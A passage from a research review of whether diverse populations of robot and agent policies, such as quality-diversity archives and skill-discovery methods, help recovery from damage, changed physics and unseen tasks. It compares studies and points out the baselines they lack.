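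That knowledge may explain much of the improvement. After losing all or part of a leg, the profile-guided robot stopped after its first trial in 50 of 72 tasks, so its result depended largely on the first choice. Absolute quality stayed low after this damage, perhaps because no variation on an intact gait suits a body with a missing limb. In a separate test of the components, removing the caution about uncertain predictions lowered final quality by 0.068. The evidence that predicting long-term performance helped was inconclusive.

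### Nine trials without an archive

*Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, 2026), also from October 2026, tests how far a robot can get with no archive at all. The robots are simulated soft bodies, made of up to 25 blocks in a 5 × 5 grid. Some blocks are actuators that expand and contract:

u_i(t) = 1 + 0.5 sin(2πft + φ_i).

Here f is the frequency and φ_i is the phase of block i. Damage freezes 20% of the actuators, and recovery means finding new phases for the rest.

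The search starts from the old gait, which doesn't use up one of the nine trials because its performance on the damaged body is already known. The first three trials change the phases at random by small, medium and large amounts. The search then fits a Gaussian process to the results and uses it to choose each of the other six trials by expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate should beat the best gait so far. Half of the candidates are variations on this best gait, and half come from anywhere in the search space. If nothing beats the old gait, the robot keeps it.

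Zhang developed the method on 75 bodies and tested it on 75 new ones, each with two patterns of damage, counting only the worse result for each body. The method improved performance on 69 of the 75 new bodies, and the average gain was about five block widths of distance. Across the bodies that had lost performance, it recovered 66.3% of the total loss, though the median body recovered only 42.1%. Random search, also given nine trials, improved only 27 bodies, so the choice of trials mattered. In a harder test on the development bodies, which removed 10% of the blocks entirely, 71 of 75 improved.

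These results weaken the case that rapid recovery requires an archive. Nine trials is close to the hexapod's median of eight, and the soft robots did not rely on 40 million simulated evaluations beforehand. Their search space was still fairly large, with up to 25 phases compared with the hexapod's 36 parameters. The starting point is probably an important difference. Zhang's search adjusts a gait that worked before the damage, while Cully and colleagues' searches without an archive started at random and found almost nothing.

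However, the soft robots had an easier problem. A frozen block still supports the body, and the robots move in only two dimensions, whereas a hexapod missing a leg can tip over. The old gait was also not the best one for the intact body. In one example, the robot travelled 21.3 block widths before the damage and 34.6 after damage and adaptation. Part of the measured recovery therefore comes from ordinary tuning that would also have helped an undamaged robot.

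An archive probably helps most when the gait that works after damage is very different from the old one, because a few adjustments to the old gait are unlikely to find it. An archive also makes more sense for a robot with a fixed design and a good simulator, because every copy of that robot can use the same archive. For a body that nobody has simulated, searching from the current gait may be the only option. Neither Cully and colleagues nor Zhang compared the two approaches on the same damaged robot. A fair test would give both approaches the same number of trials and start the archive-free search from the intact robot's best gait.

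## Do diverse populations do better when physics or goals change in simulation?

Researchers can test a population faster in a simulator than by damaging a physical robot. They can alter gravity, friction, body mass or the goal, then run every stored policy under each change. These tests suggest that archives trained with gradients often do better than small sets of skills when the change is large. But most of the experiments don't include an ordinary policy trained only for reward, so they compare kinds of diversity without showing whether diversity is better than none.

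### Eight methods with two hours of training each

*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison. It covers eight methods, four of which build archives. MAP-Elites sorts policies by a hand-designed descriptor and AURORA by a learned one, and both improve policies by random mutation. PGA-MAP-Elites and PGA-AURORA add gradient steps from deep reinforcement learning.

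The other four methods each train one latent-conditioned policy with five skills. They use either the DIAYN bonus or the DADS bonus, which rewards skills with distinctive and predictable effects. The SMERL versions apply the bonus only to episodes whose return is within 10% of a target, while the "+ reward" versions always add it to the task reward.

Each method trained for two hours per task on the same type of graphics card, with five random seeds. The archive methods make better use of parallel simulation, so they completed far more training steps in that time. The table shows the average number of training steps and the median best return across seeds on three running tasks, before any change to the physics or goals.

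| Method | Training steps | Ant | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMERL (DIAYN) | 10 million | 1,710 | 1,190 | 1,890 |
| SMERL (DADS) | 8.5 million | 1,610 | 1,170 | 1,920 |
| DIAYN + reward | 10 million | 1,340 | 1,000 | 2,130 |
| DADS + reward | 8.5 million | 1,240 | 630 | 1,890 |
| PGA-MAP-Elites | 180 million | 1,450 | 1,220 | 1,750 |
| PGA-AURORA | 110 million | 1,440 | 1,050 | 1,470 |
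| MAP-Elites | 1.6 billion | 425 | 687 | 1,230 |
| AURORA | 1.2 billion | 505 | 571 | 1,210 |

The researchers then changed the physics without retraining anything. They tried 20 levels of gravity, starting from a quarter of normal, and 20 levels of motor strength in one leg, from no power to 4.5 times normal.

When gravity or motor strength changed by less than 50%, the two archive methods with gradients did about as well as the four skill methods. MAP-Elites and AURORA did worse on every task, as expected from their weak training results. Under larger changes, the archive methods did better than the skill methods. With gravity at a quarter of normal, PGA-MAP-Elites lost at most 40% of its return, while the skill methods lost at least 60%. A quality-diversity method was best in 10 of the 12 most extreme cases.

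One likely reason is that the archives contained more unusual gaits. Chalumeau and colleagues note that the skill methods never found policies at the edges of descriptor space, where the robot walks on one foot or very asymmetrically. They expected such gaits to be more robust, which fits the argument for the foot-contact descriptor.

However, the archives also had two advantages unrelated to how they define diversity. The archive methods that used gradients trained for 11 to 21 times as many steps as the skill methods. The archives also offered far more policies to choose from. In each altered environment, the researchers ran every policy 100 times and kept the one with the highest median return. This takes 500 episodes for five skills and up to 102,400 for a full archive of 1,024 policies. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that skill methods could benefit from storing more policies.

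Measuring relative losses can make a weak method look robust here, as it did for SmolVLA. On the ant, MAP-Elites lost at most 20% of its return across the full gravity range, while most methods lost at least 70% at the extremes. But MAP-Elites had a return of only 425 under normal gravity. SMERL with the DIAYN bonus started from 1,710, so even a 70% loss would leave it with a higher return, 513.

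The skill methods also differed from one another, as SMERL's theory would predict. On the ant, SMERL with the DIAYN bonus clearly beat DIAYN + reward when motor strength changed by less than 25%. When the change exceeded 60%, DIAYN + reward did better with weakened motors and equally well with strengthened ones. Requiring every policy to be nearly optimal in training seems to help with small changes, but it can exclude the policies needed for large ones.

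Training for diversity without a task reward helped little. Plain DIAYN and DADS, which work this way, scored only about 220 on the ant in training, and their policies did badly in the altered environments.

### Hurdles, and what stored policies are worth as building blocks

Chalumeau and colleagues also tested whether a new controller could combine stored policies to solve a harder task. They placed 25 cm high hurdles every three metres in front of the half-cheetah, which had trained on flat ground. A controller trained with PPO chose which stored policy to run every ten time steps. It trained on the hurdles for 200 million steps, or 20 million choices.

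The controller learned to clear several hurdles in a row with policies from PGA-MAP-Elites or DIAYN + reward, and did about equally well with either. It failed with policies from the other six methods.

Training results did not predict which methods would succeed on the hurdles. MAP-Elites had the highest QD score on the half-cheetah, 3.05 million, but its policies did not help with the hurdles, while DIAYN + reward succeeded with a score of 1.68 million. The best return did not reliably predict success either, since both SMERL versions had a higher best return than PGA-MAP-Elites and failed.

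The hurdles experiment comes closest to testing the claim that populations provide better starting points. But the researchers did not train an ordinary PPO policy on the hurdles for the same 200 million steps, so the result shows only that some collections are better building blocks than others, not that any of them is better than training from scratch.

### Friction and mass on a two-legged walker

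*AutoQD* tests populations on BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, by changing the ground's friction or the robot's mass. It plots the return of each method's best policy against the size of the change and measures the area under the curve. A larger area means return stays high over more of the range.

They compared AutoQD with two versions of AURORA, SMERL, ordinary quality-diversity search based on foot contact, and DvD-ES, which evolves ten policies and rewards them for choosing different actions. The next table also includes the best return and the Vendi Score from the unaltered environment, averaged over three seeds.

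| Method | Vendi Score | Best return before change | Area, friction | Area, mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 12.2 | 239 | 1,430 | 296 |
| AURORA | 2.9 | 254 | 1,309 | 261 |
| LSTM-AURORA | 3.4 | 251 | 1,226 | 272 |
| DvD-ES | 1.1 | 196 | 1,204 | 114 |
| SMERL | 5.5 | 191 | 496 | 71 |
| Hand-made descriptors | 1.6 | 7 | 30 | 13 |

AutoQD did best under both kinds of change, but its area was only 9% larger than the better AURORA result for each. Its effective number of behaviours was about four times that of the AURORA methods. SMERL's population was also more diverse than either AURORA population, but it was much less robust.

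DvD-ES happens to be the most informative comparison because its ten policies behaved almost identically (its Vendi Score was 1.1), so it was close to a single policy. It reached 84% of AutoQD's area under changed friction but only 38% under changed mass, so diversity may have mattered more for mass than for friction. However, DvD-ES also used smaller networks and a different training algorithm, which may have affected these results.

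The researchers also counted how many policies in each population still earned at least 90% or 70% of the highest return that any method had achieved in the unaltered environment.

- **At 90%**, AutoQD had the most successful policies throughout, for both friction and mass.
- **At 70%**, LSTM-AURORA had many successful policies when the friction coefficient was between 1 and 3, but AutoQD and DvD-ES had more when friction rose further. For mass, LSTM-AURORA generally had the most and AutoQD came second.

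These counts favour large populations. DvD-ES has only ten policies, while an archive with four descriptor dimensions and ten intervals for each can hold 10,000. This makes it more striking that DvD-ES overtook LSTM-AURORA at high friction.

Most of AutoQD's policies did badly after a change, but a few did exceptionally well. AutoQD's average return was generally lower than that of the other leading methods. The DvD-ES policies had a fairly high average return and stayed close to it. AutoQD's population is therefore useful only if the robot can find one of the few good policies.

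### Weak training or the wrong niches?

The population built with hand-made descriptors had failed even before friction and mass changed. Its best policy earned a return of 7 in the unaltered environment, while AutoQD's earned 239. We therefore can't conclude from its very low areas that sorting policies by foot contact is useless against changes in friction and mass.

Dividing each friction area by the best return before the change gives a rough correction. The result is 6.0 for AutoQD, 6.1 for DvD-ES, 5.2 for AURORA, 4.9 for LSTM-AURORA, 4.4 for hand-made foot-contact descriptors and 2.6 for SMERL. The foot-contact archive is unremarkable by this measure. It comes first for mass, at 1.8 compared with 1.2 for AutoQD, but this mainly shows that the ratio means little when the starting return is only 7.

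PGA-MAP-Elites used the same foot-contact descriptors and found a policy that earned 332 on BipedalWalker, the highest return of any method in the paper. The descriptors therefore do not prevent good training either, and weak training is the main explanation for the low areas.

The descriptors may still have contributed to the weak training. AutoQD, both AURORA versions and the foot-contact method used the same evolutionary optimiser, but only the foot-contact method failed to learn to walk. With two feet and ten intervals for each, its archive had only 100 cells, so the optimiser had fewer stored solutions to build on. The researchers did not run the shift test on the PGA-MAP-Elites archive, so the results do not show whether foot-contact niches contain good substitutes.

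Chalumeau and colleagues provide better evidence on descriptors, because they tested pairs of methods that differ mainly in how they describe behaviour. AURORA adapted almost as well as MAP-Elites, and PGA-AURORA almost as well as PGA-MAP-Elites, so a learned descriptor can replace foot contact with little loss of adaptability when gravity or leg strength changes. But PGA-AURORA lost about as large a share of its return as the skill methods, which had the same prior knowledge of the task. Some of PGA-MAP-Elites' advantage may therefore come from a person choosing a suitable descriptor.

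The descriptor matters more when the goal moves, because the population then needs policies that go to different places. Chalumeau and colleagues trained DIAYN + reward and DADS + reward on an ant that could walk in any direction, first with a diversity bonus based on the ant's position and then with one based on its whole state. The whole-state bonus can reward different joint angles even if the ant stays in one place. With that bonus, DIAYN + reward covered 40% less area than with the position bonus, and DADS + reward covered about 75% less.

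### Moving the goal

Pierrot and colleagues tested an archive whose descriptor matched the change exactly. In the ant maze, QD-PG had stored policies by the ant's final position. The researchers then moved the goal to a random place and searched the archive with Bayesian optimisation, much as Intelligent Trial and Error does, with a limit of 20 trials. They repeated this for 100 random goals.

The score in this maze is minus the ant's closest distance to the goal during an episode, so 0 is perfect. The chosen policies averaged −10, with a standard deviation of 9. Pierrot and colleagues count the original task as solved when the score is above −10, so the average is exactly at that threshold and the ant must have failed to reach some goals. Still, 20 trials take only 60,000 steps, a tiny fraction of the original training.

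SMERL's theory does not cover moved goals. A quality-diversity archive can still handle them because it keeps a policy for each corner of the maze, no matter how little reward that policy gets in training.

The experiment doesn't establish that a population beats an ordinary policy. Pierrot and colleagues describe QD-PG as more robust than conventional policy gradient methods, but their main results give no scores for those methods on the moved goals. A comparison would also have to separate robustness from exploration, because the conventional methods got stuck in the maze even with the original goal, where soft actor-critic scored −26 and TD3 −35. A fairer comparison would use a single policy that could at least solve the original task.

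In a similar maze, Chalumeau and colleagues moved the goal to ten new positions and found less benefit from a large archive. PGA-MAP-Elites and PGA-AURORA performed about as well as DIAYN + reward and DADS + reward, although the first two had explored much more of the maze. All the skill methods had found that the ant could jump over a wall and go straight to the goal. The researchers note that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm did not find the jump, so a diversity bonus can help with exploration even when it produces only five policies.

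### A comparison with reward-only policies

Zahavy and colleagues included the baselines that the experiments above lack. Their method, DOMiNO, trained ten policies on a simulated walker, first to stand and then, in a separate task, to walk. It encouraged the policies to differ in their typical joint positions and speeds, but required each to earn at least 90% of the best return.

The researchers then applied five kinds of change. Four altered the robot's body or the physics, and the fifth disabled two joints for a fixed time in every 50 steps. In each altered environment, they ran each of the ten policies for ten episodes, then scored the best one over another 40. They divided this score by the score that a single policy trained only for reward got in the same environment.

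For small changes, DOMiNO's chosen policy earned about as much reward as the single policy. As the changes grew, it earned 1.5 to 2 times as much. Since the ten reward-only policies described earlier did about as well as a single one, most of the gain must have come from the differences between DOMiNO's policies.

This result is more convincing than SMERL's own experiment because Zahavy and colleagues trained 20 sets of policies instead of three and chose each method's settings from its training results, without looking at the altered environments. They also tested SMERL's rule for combining reward and diversity, using DOMiNO's diversity bonus. With some tuning, they got a useful set of policies from it, but they struggled to match DOMiNO's results across all the changes and tasks.

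However, both tasks used the same simulated body. DOMiNO also trains all its policies as one latent-conditioned network. If the reward-only policies shared a network too, they were more likely to become copies of one another than policies trained separately, so ten separate training runs might be a stronger baseline.

### Better returns can matter more than more skills

Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, tested QDAC, a method that uses a latent-conditioned policy to perform a continuous range of skills. QDAC uses the same kind of constraint that URSA later applied on a real robot, but with hand-designed descriptors. A variant, QDAC-MB, also learns a model of the environment.

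The researchers compared both versions with several other methods, including PPGA, QD-PG, DOMiNO, SMERL and DCG-ME, an earlier form of DCRL-MAP-Elites. They repeated each experiment ten times. They did no retraining in the first four tests, but in the last they trained a new controller to choose between skills.

| Test | Best method | How QDAC did |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with hurdles | QDAC-MB | QDAC-MB consistently cleared higher hurdles than the other methods |
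| Humanoid with a failing knee motor | PPGA | QDAC still earned over 5,000 with no control of the knee |
| Ant with changed gravity | PPGA and DOMiNO | QDAC-MB was slightly behind, and QDAC did not adapt |
| Walker with changed friction | PPGA and DCG-ME | QDAC was only marginally behind |
| Ant with a wall in its way | QDAC | QDAC was significantly better than the other methods |

Grillotti and colleagues conclude in their abstract that QDAC adapts better than the other methods in these five environments, but a version of QDAC came first in only two. PPGA was best or among the best in the other three. In training, PPGA had found fewer usable skills than QDAC, but their returns were higher. A skill with a high return before the change can lose a considerable part of it and still beat a more suitable skill whose return was never very high.

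QDAC's wider range of skills seems to have helped most with obstacles. Getting past a hurdle or a wall takes a movement that normal running does not include, such as a high jump or a sidestep. Changed gravity and friction affect every step the robot takes, and high training returns may prepare it better for that than a wide range of skills.

### Missing baselines

Testing whether some member of a diverse population still performs well after physics or goals change requires two baselines. Comparing the population with a single policy trained only for reward shows whether having multiple policies helps. Comparing it with the same number of policies trained only for reward, given the same number of trials, shows whether diversity helps. The table lists which baselines each study reports in its shift tests.

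| Study | Changes tested | Single reward-only policy | Equal number of reward-only policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMERL experiment | obstacles, forces, motor failure | yes | yes, five |
| Zahavy and colleagues | body, physics, motor failure | yes | yes, ten |
| Chalumeau and colleagues | gravity, leg strength, goal | no | no |
| *AutoQD* | friction, mass | no | no |
| Pierrot and colleagues | goal | none in the main results | none in the main results |
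| Grillotti and colleagues | obstacles, motor failure, gravity, friction | none among the listed baselines | none among the listed baselines |

The experiments that include both baselines use five or ten policies, and those with large archives include neither baseline. A single well-trained policy might, for example, have matched PGA-MAP-Elites in weak gravity. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the PGA-MAP-Elites archive beat sets of five skills, but those skills had been trained partly to differ from one another, which an ordinary policy would not have needed.

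The missing comparison would have taken little extra compute, because Chalumeau and colleagues had already trained soft actor-critic agents with five seeds to set SMERL's target return. Running those agents in the altered environments would have provided a single-policy baseline and a set of five independently trained policies, as many as the skill methods had. PGA-MAP-Elites also trains one policy purely for return to update its critic. Testing that policy alone would have shown how much the rest of the archive added.

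## Does behavioural diversity help with levels and tasks not met in training?

A stored collection of varied policies can give an agent a better start on its next task, but there is much less evidence that it already contains a policy that solves levels not used in training. A new level is usually a harder test than altered gravity or friction. When friction changes a little, a walking robot can move roughly as before, but in a new maze the old sequence of moves leads into a wall.

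### Ten levels of Zelda

In the most direct attempt, which had poor results, Windsor, O'Shea and Wu (2023, *Exploring Novel Quality Diversity Methods For Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*) evolved networks to play a simplified version of the video game Zelda, in which the player must find a key and take it to a door. They used MAP-Elites but sorted networks by which of ten levels they won, rather than by how they moved. A network that wins only the first and third levels belongs in cell 1010000000, one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. They hoped that networks able to win some levels would be good parents for networks able to win others.

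In the table, one evaluation means playing all ten levels. Differential MAP-Elites and CMA-ME are variants that use earlier results to propose better mutations.

| Method | Evaluations | Filled cells | Most levels won by one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 570,000 | 10 | 2 |
| Differential MAP-Elites | 871,000 | 2 | 1 |
| CMA-ME | 350,082 | 7 | 2 |
| Explorer-follower, one archive supplies parents | 13,000 | 277 | 7 |
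| Explorer-follower, both archives supply parents | 45,000 | 166 | 6 |

Explorer-follower, the researchers' own variant, gives each network 50,000 steps per level and keeps a second archive of the networks that win the same levels fastest. But in the run that reached seven levels, all parents came from the first archive, so the algorithm was effectively ordinary MAP-Elites with very long episodes. A person needs about 200 steps per level. A network that moves erratically for 250 times as long has a good chance of reaching the key and then the door by chance, so seven wins are weak evidence of skill.

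Windsor and colleagues found little sign that success on one level carried over to others. In the explorer-follower runs, 99.8% of the networks they evaluated were mutations of networks that could already win at least one level, yet hundreds of the stored networks could win only three to five levels.

This is a real failure, but it is weak evidence about whether diversity helps generalisation. The researchers used the same ten levels to define the cells and to calculate the scores, and they report no test on held-out levels. The search was also too weak to learn the training levels. It relied on mutation to train networks with about 7,000 weights, and the researchers had no gradient-trained agent for comparison. Ten levels is also very few, whereas LEEP, for example, trained on 200 levels of each game.

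The descriptor made matters worse because it records results instead of behaviour. Every network that wins nothing competes for the same cell, whether it stands still or explores half the level, so the archive has almost no variety to build on until wins start to appear. Windsor and colleagues added cells for networks that pick up a key without finishing the level, simplified the view of the game and added a reward for exploring. With these changes, the search filled 56 cells in 80,000 evaluations, but no network won more than one level.

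### Solving one maze and exploring the next

MAP-Elites can search well when its descriptor suits the task. In *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, Feiden and Garcke (2023) generated 100 small mazes that rewarded straight-line closeness to the exit, the same kind of deceptive reward as in the novelty search experiments. They trained a small network from scratch on each maze and repeated everything with six random seeds.

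MAP-Elites produced a network that reached the exit in about 87% of these trials, while soft actor-critic did so in 16%. An evolution strategy that followed reward found a solution in 60% of trials but still had one at the end in only 18%. The best method succeeded in 94% of trials. It replaced MAP-Elites' grid with a free-form archive of 72 networks, which it cut to 20 networks every 20 generations by repeatedly removing the worse of the two that behaved most alike.

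Each maze was a separate learning problem, and no network had to cross a maze other than its own. The experiment therefore shows that diversity helps a search escape dead ends, but not whether the resulting networks learned anything that would be useful outside their own maze.

In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, Velez and Clune (2014) evolved simulated robots in one maze with novelty search and moved them to new mazes. The transferred robots explored significantly more of a new maze than robots with random controllers, and a new search that started from them solved the maze faster. But robots evolved with an ordinary reward for approaching the exit transferred about equally well. The general skill seems to have come from learning to get around a maze at all, and novelty search added no measurable benefit.

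### An archive around each trained policy

A stored policy doesn't have to solve a new task immediately to be useful. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, tested archives as starting points for further training. Their method, TeLAPA, combines ordinary deep reinforcement learning with MAP-Elites:

1. Train a policy on the current task with PPO.
2. Mutate it and its descendants 1,000 times, and run each mutant for 50 episodes. Store the mutants that still succeed at the task and behave differently enough from those already stored. The archive aims for 256 policies and can hold up to 384.
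3. When the next task arrives, draw a few candidates from all the archives so far. The first is a policy that did very well on its own task, and each later one is the policy whose behaviour is farthest from those already chosen.
4. Train each candidate briefly on the new task. Among those that end close to the best success rate, favour the ones that improved quickly.
5. Go back to the chosen candidate's stored weights and train it fully with PPO.

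The descriptor consists of eight numbers from a network that encodes trajectories. Old descriptors go out of date because this network keeps learning, so TeLAPA recalculates them after every task.

The main test used MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world puzzles in which the agent sees only its surroundings and gets a reward only if it succeeds. The agent learned five tasks in turn: walk to a named object, pick one up, unlock a door with a key, clear an obstacle to reach an object, and find a hidden key in a maze. It then attempted all five again in new layouts. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

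| Method | Success on second visit | Steps to regain competence (millions) | Share of tasks learned on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeLAPA | 0.706 | 3.35 | 0.50 |
| TeLAPA without updated descriptors | 0.507 | 5.59 | 0.38 |
| One policy, trained on each task in turn | 0.588 | 6.55 | 0.37 |
| One stored policy per task | 0.525 | 5.49 | 0.30 |
| New policy for every visit | 0.374 | 7.75 | 0.33 |

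The first two columns cover tasks that the agent had met before. The last column is closer to the question of new tasks, and TeLAPA's lead there is less certain. The best single-policy method, which protects the weights that mattered for earlier tasks, learned 0.41 of the tasks, and its confidence interval overlaps with TeLAPA's. By the end of the sequence, forgetting had also cut TeLAPA's success on tasks it had learned by an average of 63%, so its strength was in relearning them.

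TeLAPA kept its advantage when the order of the tasks changed. With the hardest tasks first, it had a success rate of 0.903 on the second visit, compared with 0.690 for the best single-policy method. In a scrambled order, the rates were 0.927 and 0.807. But the advantage depended on the baselines exploring poorly. When Lillo and Cheney gave every method a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, TeLAPA reached 0.681, while a method that slightly shrinks and perturbs a single policy's weights between tasks reached 0.724.

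Building and searching the archives took about 86 million environment steps, or 8.6 million for each of the ten task visits, on top of the PPO training that all methods received. TeLAPA regained competence only 3.2 million steps sooner than the single policy trained on each task in turn. If the archive steps are counted, as they would be on a physical robot, the single policy needs fewer in total. A fairer comparison would give the other methods the same number of extra steps.

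### The best old policy is not always the best start

Lillo and Cheney also tested whether keeping the archive helped once its best member was known. For each pair of an old and a new task, they took the best policy on the old task and the candidates that were nearly as good there, then trained them all briefly on the new task. In 35.5% of pairs, at least one of the other candidates beat the policy that had been best on the old task. Some of these wins may be luck, because any difference above zero counted. In the other 64.5%, keeping only the old task's best policy would have lost nothing relative to these candidates.

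The kind of variety mattered. On some tasks, candidates did better if their ancestors had passed through many different archives, but on others this made little difference. On several second visits to a task, candidates did better if their ancestors had been trained on its original version. Forcing more variety into the archives by taking 10% to 30% of parents from other tasks' archives lowered success from 0.706 to between 0.598 and 0.638. This fits the earlier argument that policies must differ in whatever the change disrupts.

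A second experiment changed only the ground friction of simulated robots. Each robot trained at five friction levels, from half to one and a half times normal, and then at all five again, for a million steps each time. Competence is the robot's return divided by a reference return, capped at 1. The right-hand columns show how much competence in earlier conditions had changed by the end.

| Robot | Mean competence, single policy | Mean competence, TeLAPA | Later change, single policy | Later change, TeLAPA |
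|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.379 | 0.317 | +0.036 | +0.051 |
| Hopper | 0.603 | 0.629 | −0.581 | −0.179 |
| Walker2D | 0.883 | 0.779 | −0.395 | +0.215 |

The single policy, which just kept training, was clearly better on two of the three robots, and on the third, the hopper, the difference was within the uncertainty. TeLAPA retained more of what it had learned earlier on all three. Lillo and Cheney reused their MiniGrid settings without tuning, so a tuned version might match the single policy. But when tasks differ only in friction, the latest policy is probably a good starting point, and an archive has less to add than when one task needs a key and the next needs a clear path.

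### Specialists for each kind of physics

TeLAPA is told when a new task begins, but the agent in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (Vicco Zarate and Vicco, 2026) has to work this out. It evolves small networks without gradients and stores frozen copies of the successful ones. It sorts these policies into niches by the kind of physics they worked in, not by how they behave.

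On CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, the agent fits a simple model of the dynamics for each niche. If the current model starts to predict badly, the agent looks for a stored model that fits better or opens a new niche. At test time it no longer changes any weights. It only chooses which specialist to use, by updating its belief b(j) that the current physics belongs to niche j:

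b′(j) ∝ b(j) × N(u; μ_j, 0.2²) × exp(L_j).

Here u is the last episode's return divided by the return that counts as solving the task, and μ_j is the value of u expected from the chosen specialist in niche j. N is the normal density, and L_j measures how well niche j's model predicted the observed motion. Suppose the agent considers Earth and Jupiter equally likely and tries a specialist expected to earn a u of 1 on Earth and 0.5 on Jupiter. If it earns 0.5, the return alone lowers the agent's probability for Earth from 50% to about 4%.

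Vicco Zarate and Vicco trained the agent on "Mars", "Jupiter" and "Earth" in turn, each with different gravity and poles. They then tested it on those three and on two new worlds: "Neptune", which is close to Earth, and a "brown dwarf" with five times Earth's gravity. The agent solved 63% of test episodes without an archive, 59% with an archive but no niches, and 83% with both. The version with niches also stored about 16 specialists instead of 5 and restarted parts of its learning after each detected change, so the niches were not the only difference.

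The rule for choosing a specialist mattered just as much. With the same archives, an agent that always played the top-rated specialist for the niche it recognised solved only 59% of episodes, because the stored ratings were often wrong and the agent never corrected them.

A separate experiment trained the agent and several standard algorithms for the same number of steps. The table shows mean test returns over 50 runs, where the maximum possible return is 500.

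| World | Met in training | Physics-indexed agent | PPO | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | first | 480 | 488 | 496 |
| Jupiter | second | 461 | 22 | 52 |
| Earth | last | 498 | 498 | 500 |
| Neptune | no | 493 | 498 | 500 |
| Brown dwarf | no | 382 | 380 | 394 |

The archive preserved the agent's performance on Jupiter, where the standard algorithms had lost almost all their skill, but gave it no advantage in either new world. In new conditions on HalfCheetah, it earned 1,915 on an icy floor and 996 in a strong headwind, while soft actor-critic earned 6,774 and 2,642. Storing specialist policies protects skills for conditions that return, but here a single well-trained policy did at least as well in conditions that had never occurred.

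### Do niches have to be maintained on purpose?

Ordinary training can sometimes produce a useful mixture of policies without any niches. Feiden, Paparella and Garcke (2024), in *Generalizing Diversity with the Signature Transform*, compared two MAP-Elites populations with 48 conventionally trained agents, all on CartPole. One archive sorted policies by the cart's final position and the pole's final angle. The other used the signature transform, which summarises a whole trajectory, including the order in which things happened. Its second-order coefficients are

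s_ij = ∫∫ dX_i(u₁) dX_j(u₂), over all times u₁ < u₂,

where X_i and X_j are two of the recorded quantities. Suppose one path goes one unit right and then one unit up, while another goes up first. Both end at the same point, so a descriptor based on final position treats them as identical. The coefficient for "right, then up" is 1 for the first path and 0 for the second. With time, four state variables and terms up to third order, each policy has a descriptor of 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 numbers.

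The researchers then ran every policy ten times in each of 400 altered versions of CartPole, with gravity between 0 and 100 (normally 9.81) and pole length between 0 and 10 (normally 1). For each version, they recorded the best policy's average return.

| Population | Policies | Policies that contributed a best result | Mean best return (maximum 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive by final position | 612 | 34 | 146.6 |
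| Archive by signature | 127 | 20 | 255.5 |
| Conventional agents | 48 | 16 | 253.6 |

The archive that used final position as its descriptor held nearly five times as many policies as the one that used the signature. Almost all the policies in the larger archive solved the original task, but together they coped much worse with the changes. A cart's final position is evidently a poor guide to how its policy balances the pole.

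The conventional agents matched the better archive with fewer than half as many policies, and therefore fewer trials. Nobody had trained them to differ, but they came from four algorithms, three of which use gradients, with 12 agents from each. Using several algorithms may have produced more variety than repeating one, which gave Zahavy and colleagues near-copies of the same walker. The gradient-trained agents may also have been more robust individually. Feiden and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal, and CartPole is a very simple task, but training with several algorithms is an easy alternative that larger comparisons ought to include.

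In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write control programs, watch how they behaved and revise them. The search keeps some variety by removing duplicates, but it retains only the 16 highest-scoring programs and reserves no niches for unusual behaviour. On ten test tracks in a car-racing game, the resulting programs averaged 96.4 out of 100, compared with 94.5 for PPO. On a lunar landing task, they scored 0.82, slightly below PPO's 0.85.

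This search still encouraged diversity deliberately, because one of its prompts asks the language model for a strategy fundamentally different from those of the parent programs. Removing that prompt lowered performance by 11% on car racing but did not lower it on lunar landing. Hu and colleagues also explored combining programs from the population to improve generalisation, which can help only if the programs make different mistakes. Encouraging variety when new candidates are created may therefore be an alternative to protecting it when the search selects survivors. Neither approach guarantees complementary skills. RePPO's language models developed distinct styles but solved no more new mathematics problems than independently trained ones.

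Deliberate diversity helped with unfamiliar problems in chess. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues trained a team of players based on AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. The team was a latent-conditioned policy, meaning that an extra input determines which player it acts as, and it earned a bonus for playing in different ways. It solved twice as many challenging puzzles as AlphaZero, including the Penrose positions, which are notoriously hard for chess programs. It also outperformed a more uniform team. Its members specialised in different openings, and choosing a player for each opening gained 50 Elo points over AlphaZero, an expected score of about 57% against it. However, a chess program can examine every member's suggestion before it moves, whereas a robot usually has to try a policy to find out whether it works.

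### Switching after getting stuck

An agent can also switch to another approach from the archive within a single attempt when it stops making progress. *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with prompts for a language model that directs a simulated agent to carry objects around a house. MAP-Elites evolves the wording of the prompts, without training a policy, and sorts them by how much the agent gathers information and how consistently its actions advance the task.

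If ten steps pass without progress, the system returns to the last checkpoint and switches to the untried prompt whose behaviour is farthest from the current one. Success was 0.47 with this rule and 0.31 without any switching. It was 0.41 when the system switched prompts without considering behaviour, so most of the gain did not depend on picking a very different prompt. Xu and colleagues report no version that returned to the checkpoint and tried the same prompt again, so part of the gain may have come from returning to the checkpoint. A physical robot that has dropped an object or fallen over can't do that.

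They also tried stall detection and switching on a navigation task in 11 buildings not used in training. An existing neural network did the routine navigation, and an archived recovery policy took over briefly whenever the network got stuck. The success rate rose from 35.2% to 37.3% over 1,839 episodes, or about 39 more successful trips.

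## How should robustness be measured when the result is a population?

A single policy has one expected return under a given shift, but a population has one for each member. Which of these returns matters depends on how the agent chooses a policy after the shift and how many trials it can use to choose. Experiments differ so much on both points that their scores are hard to compare.

### What the selection budget lets a result claim

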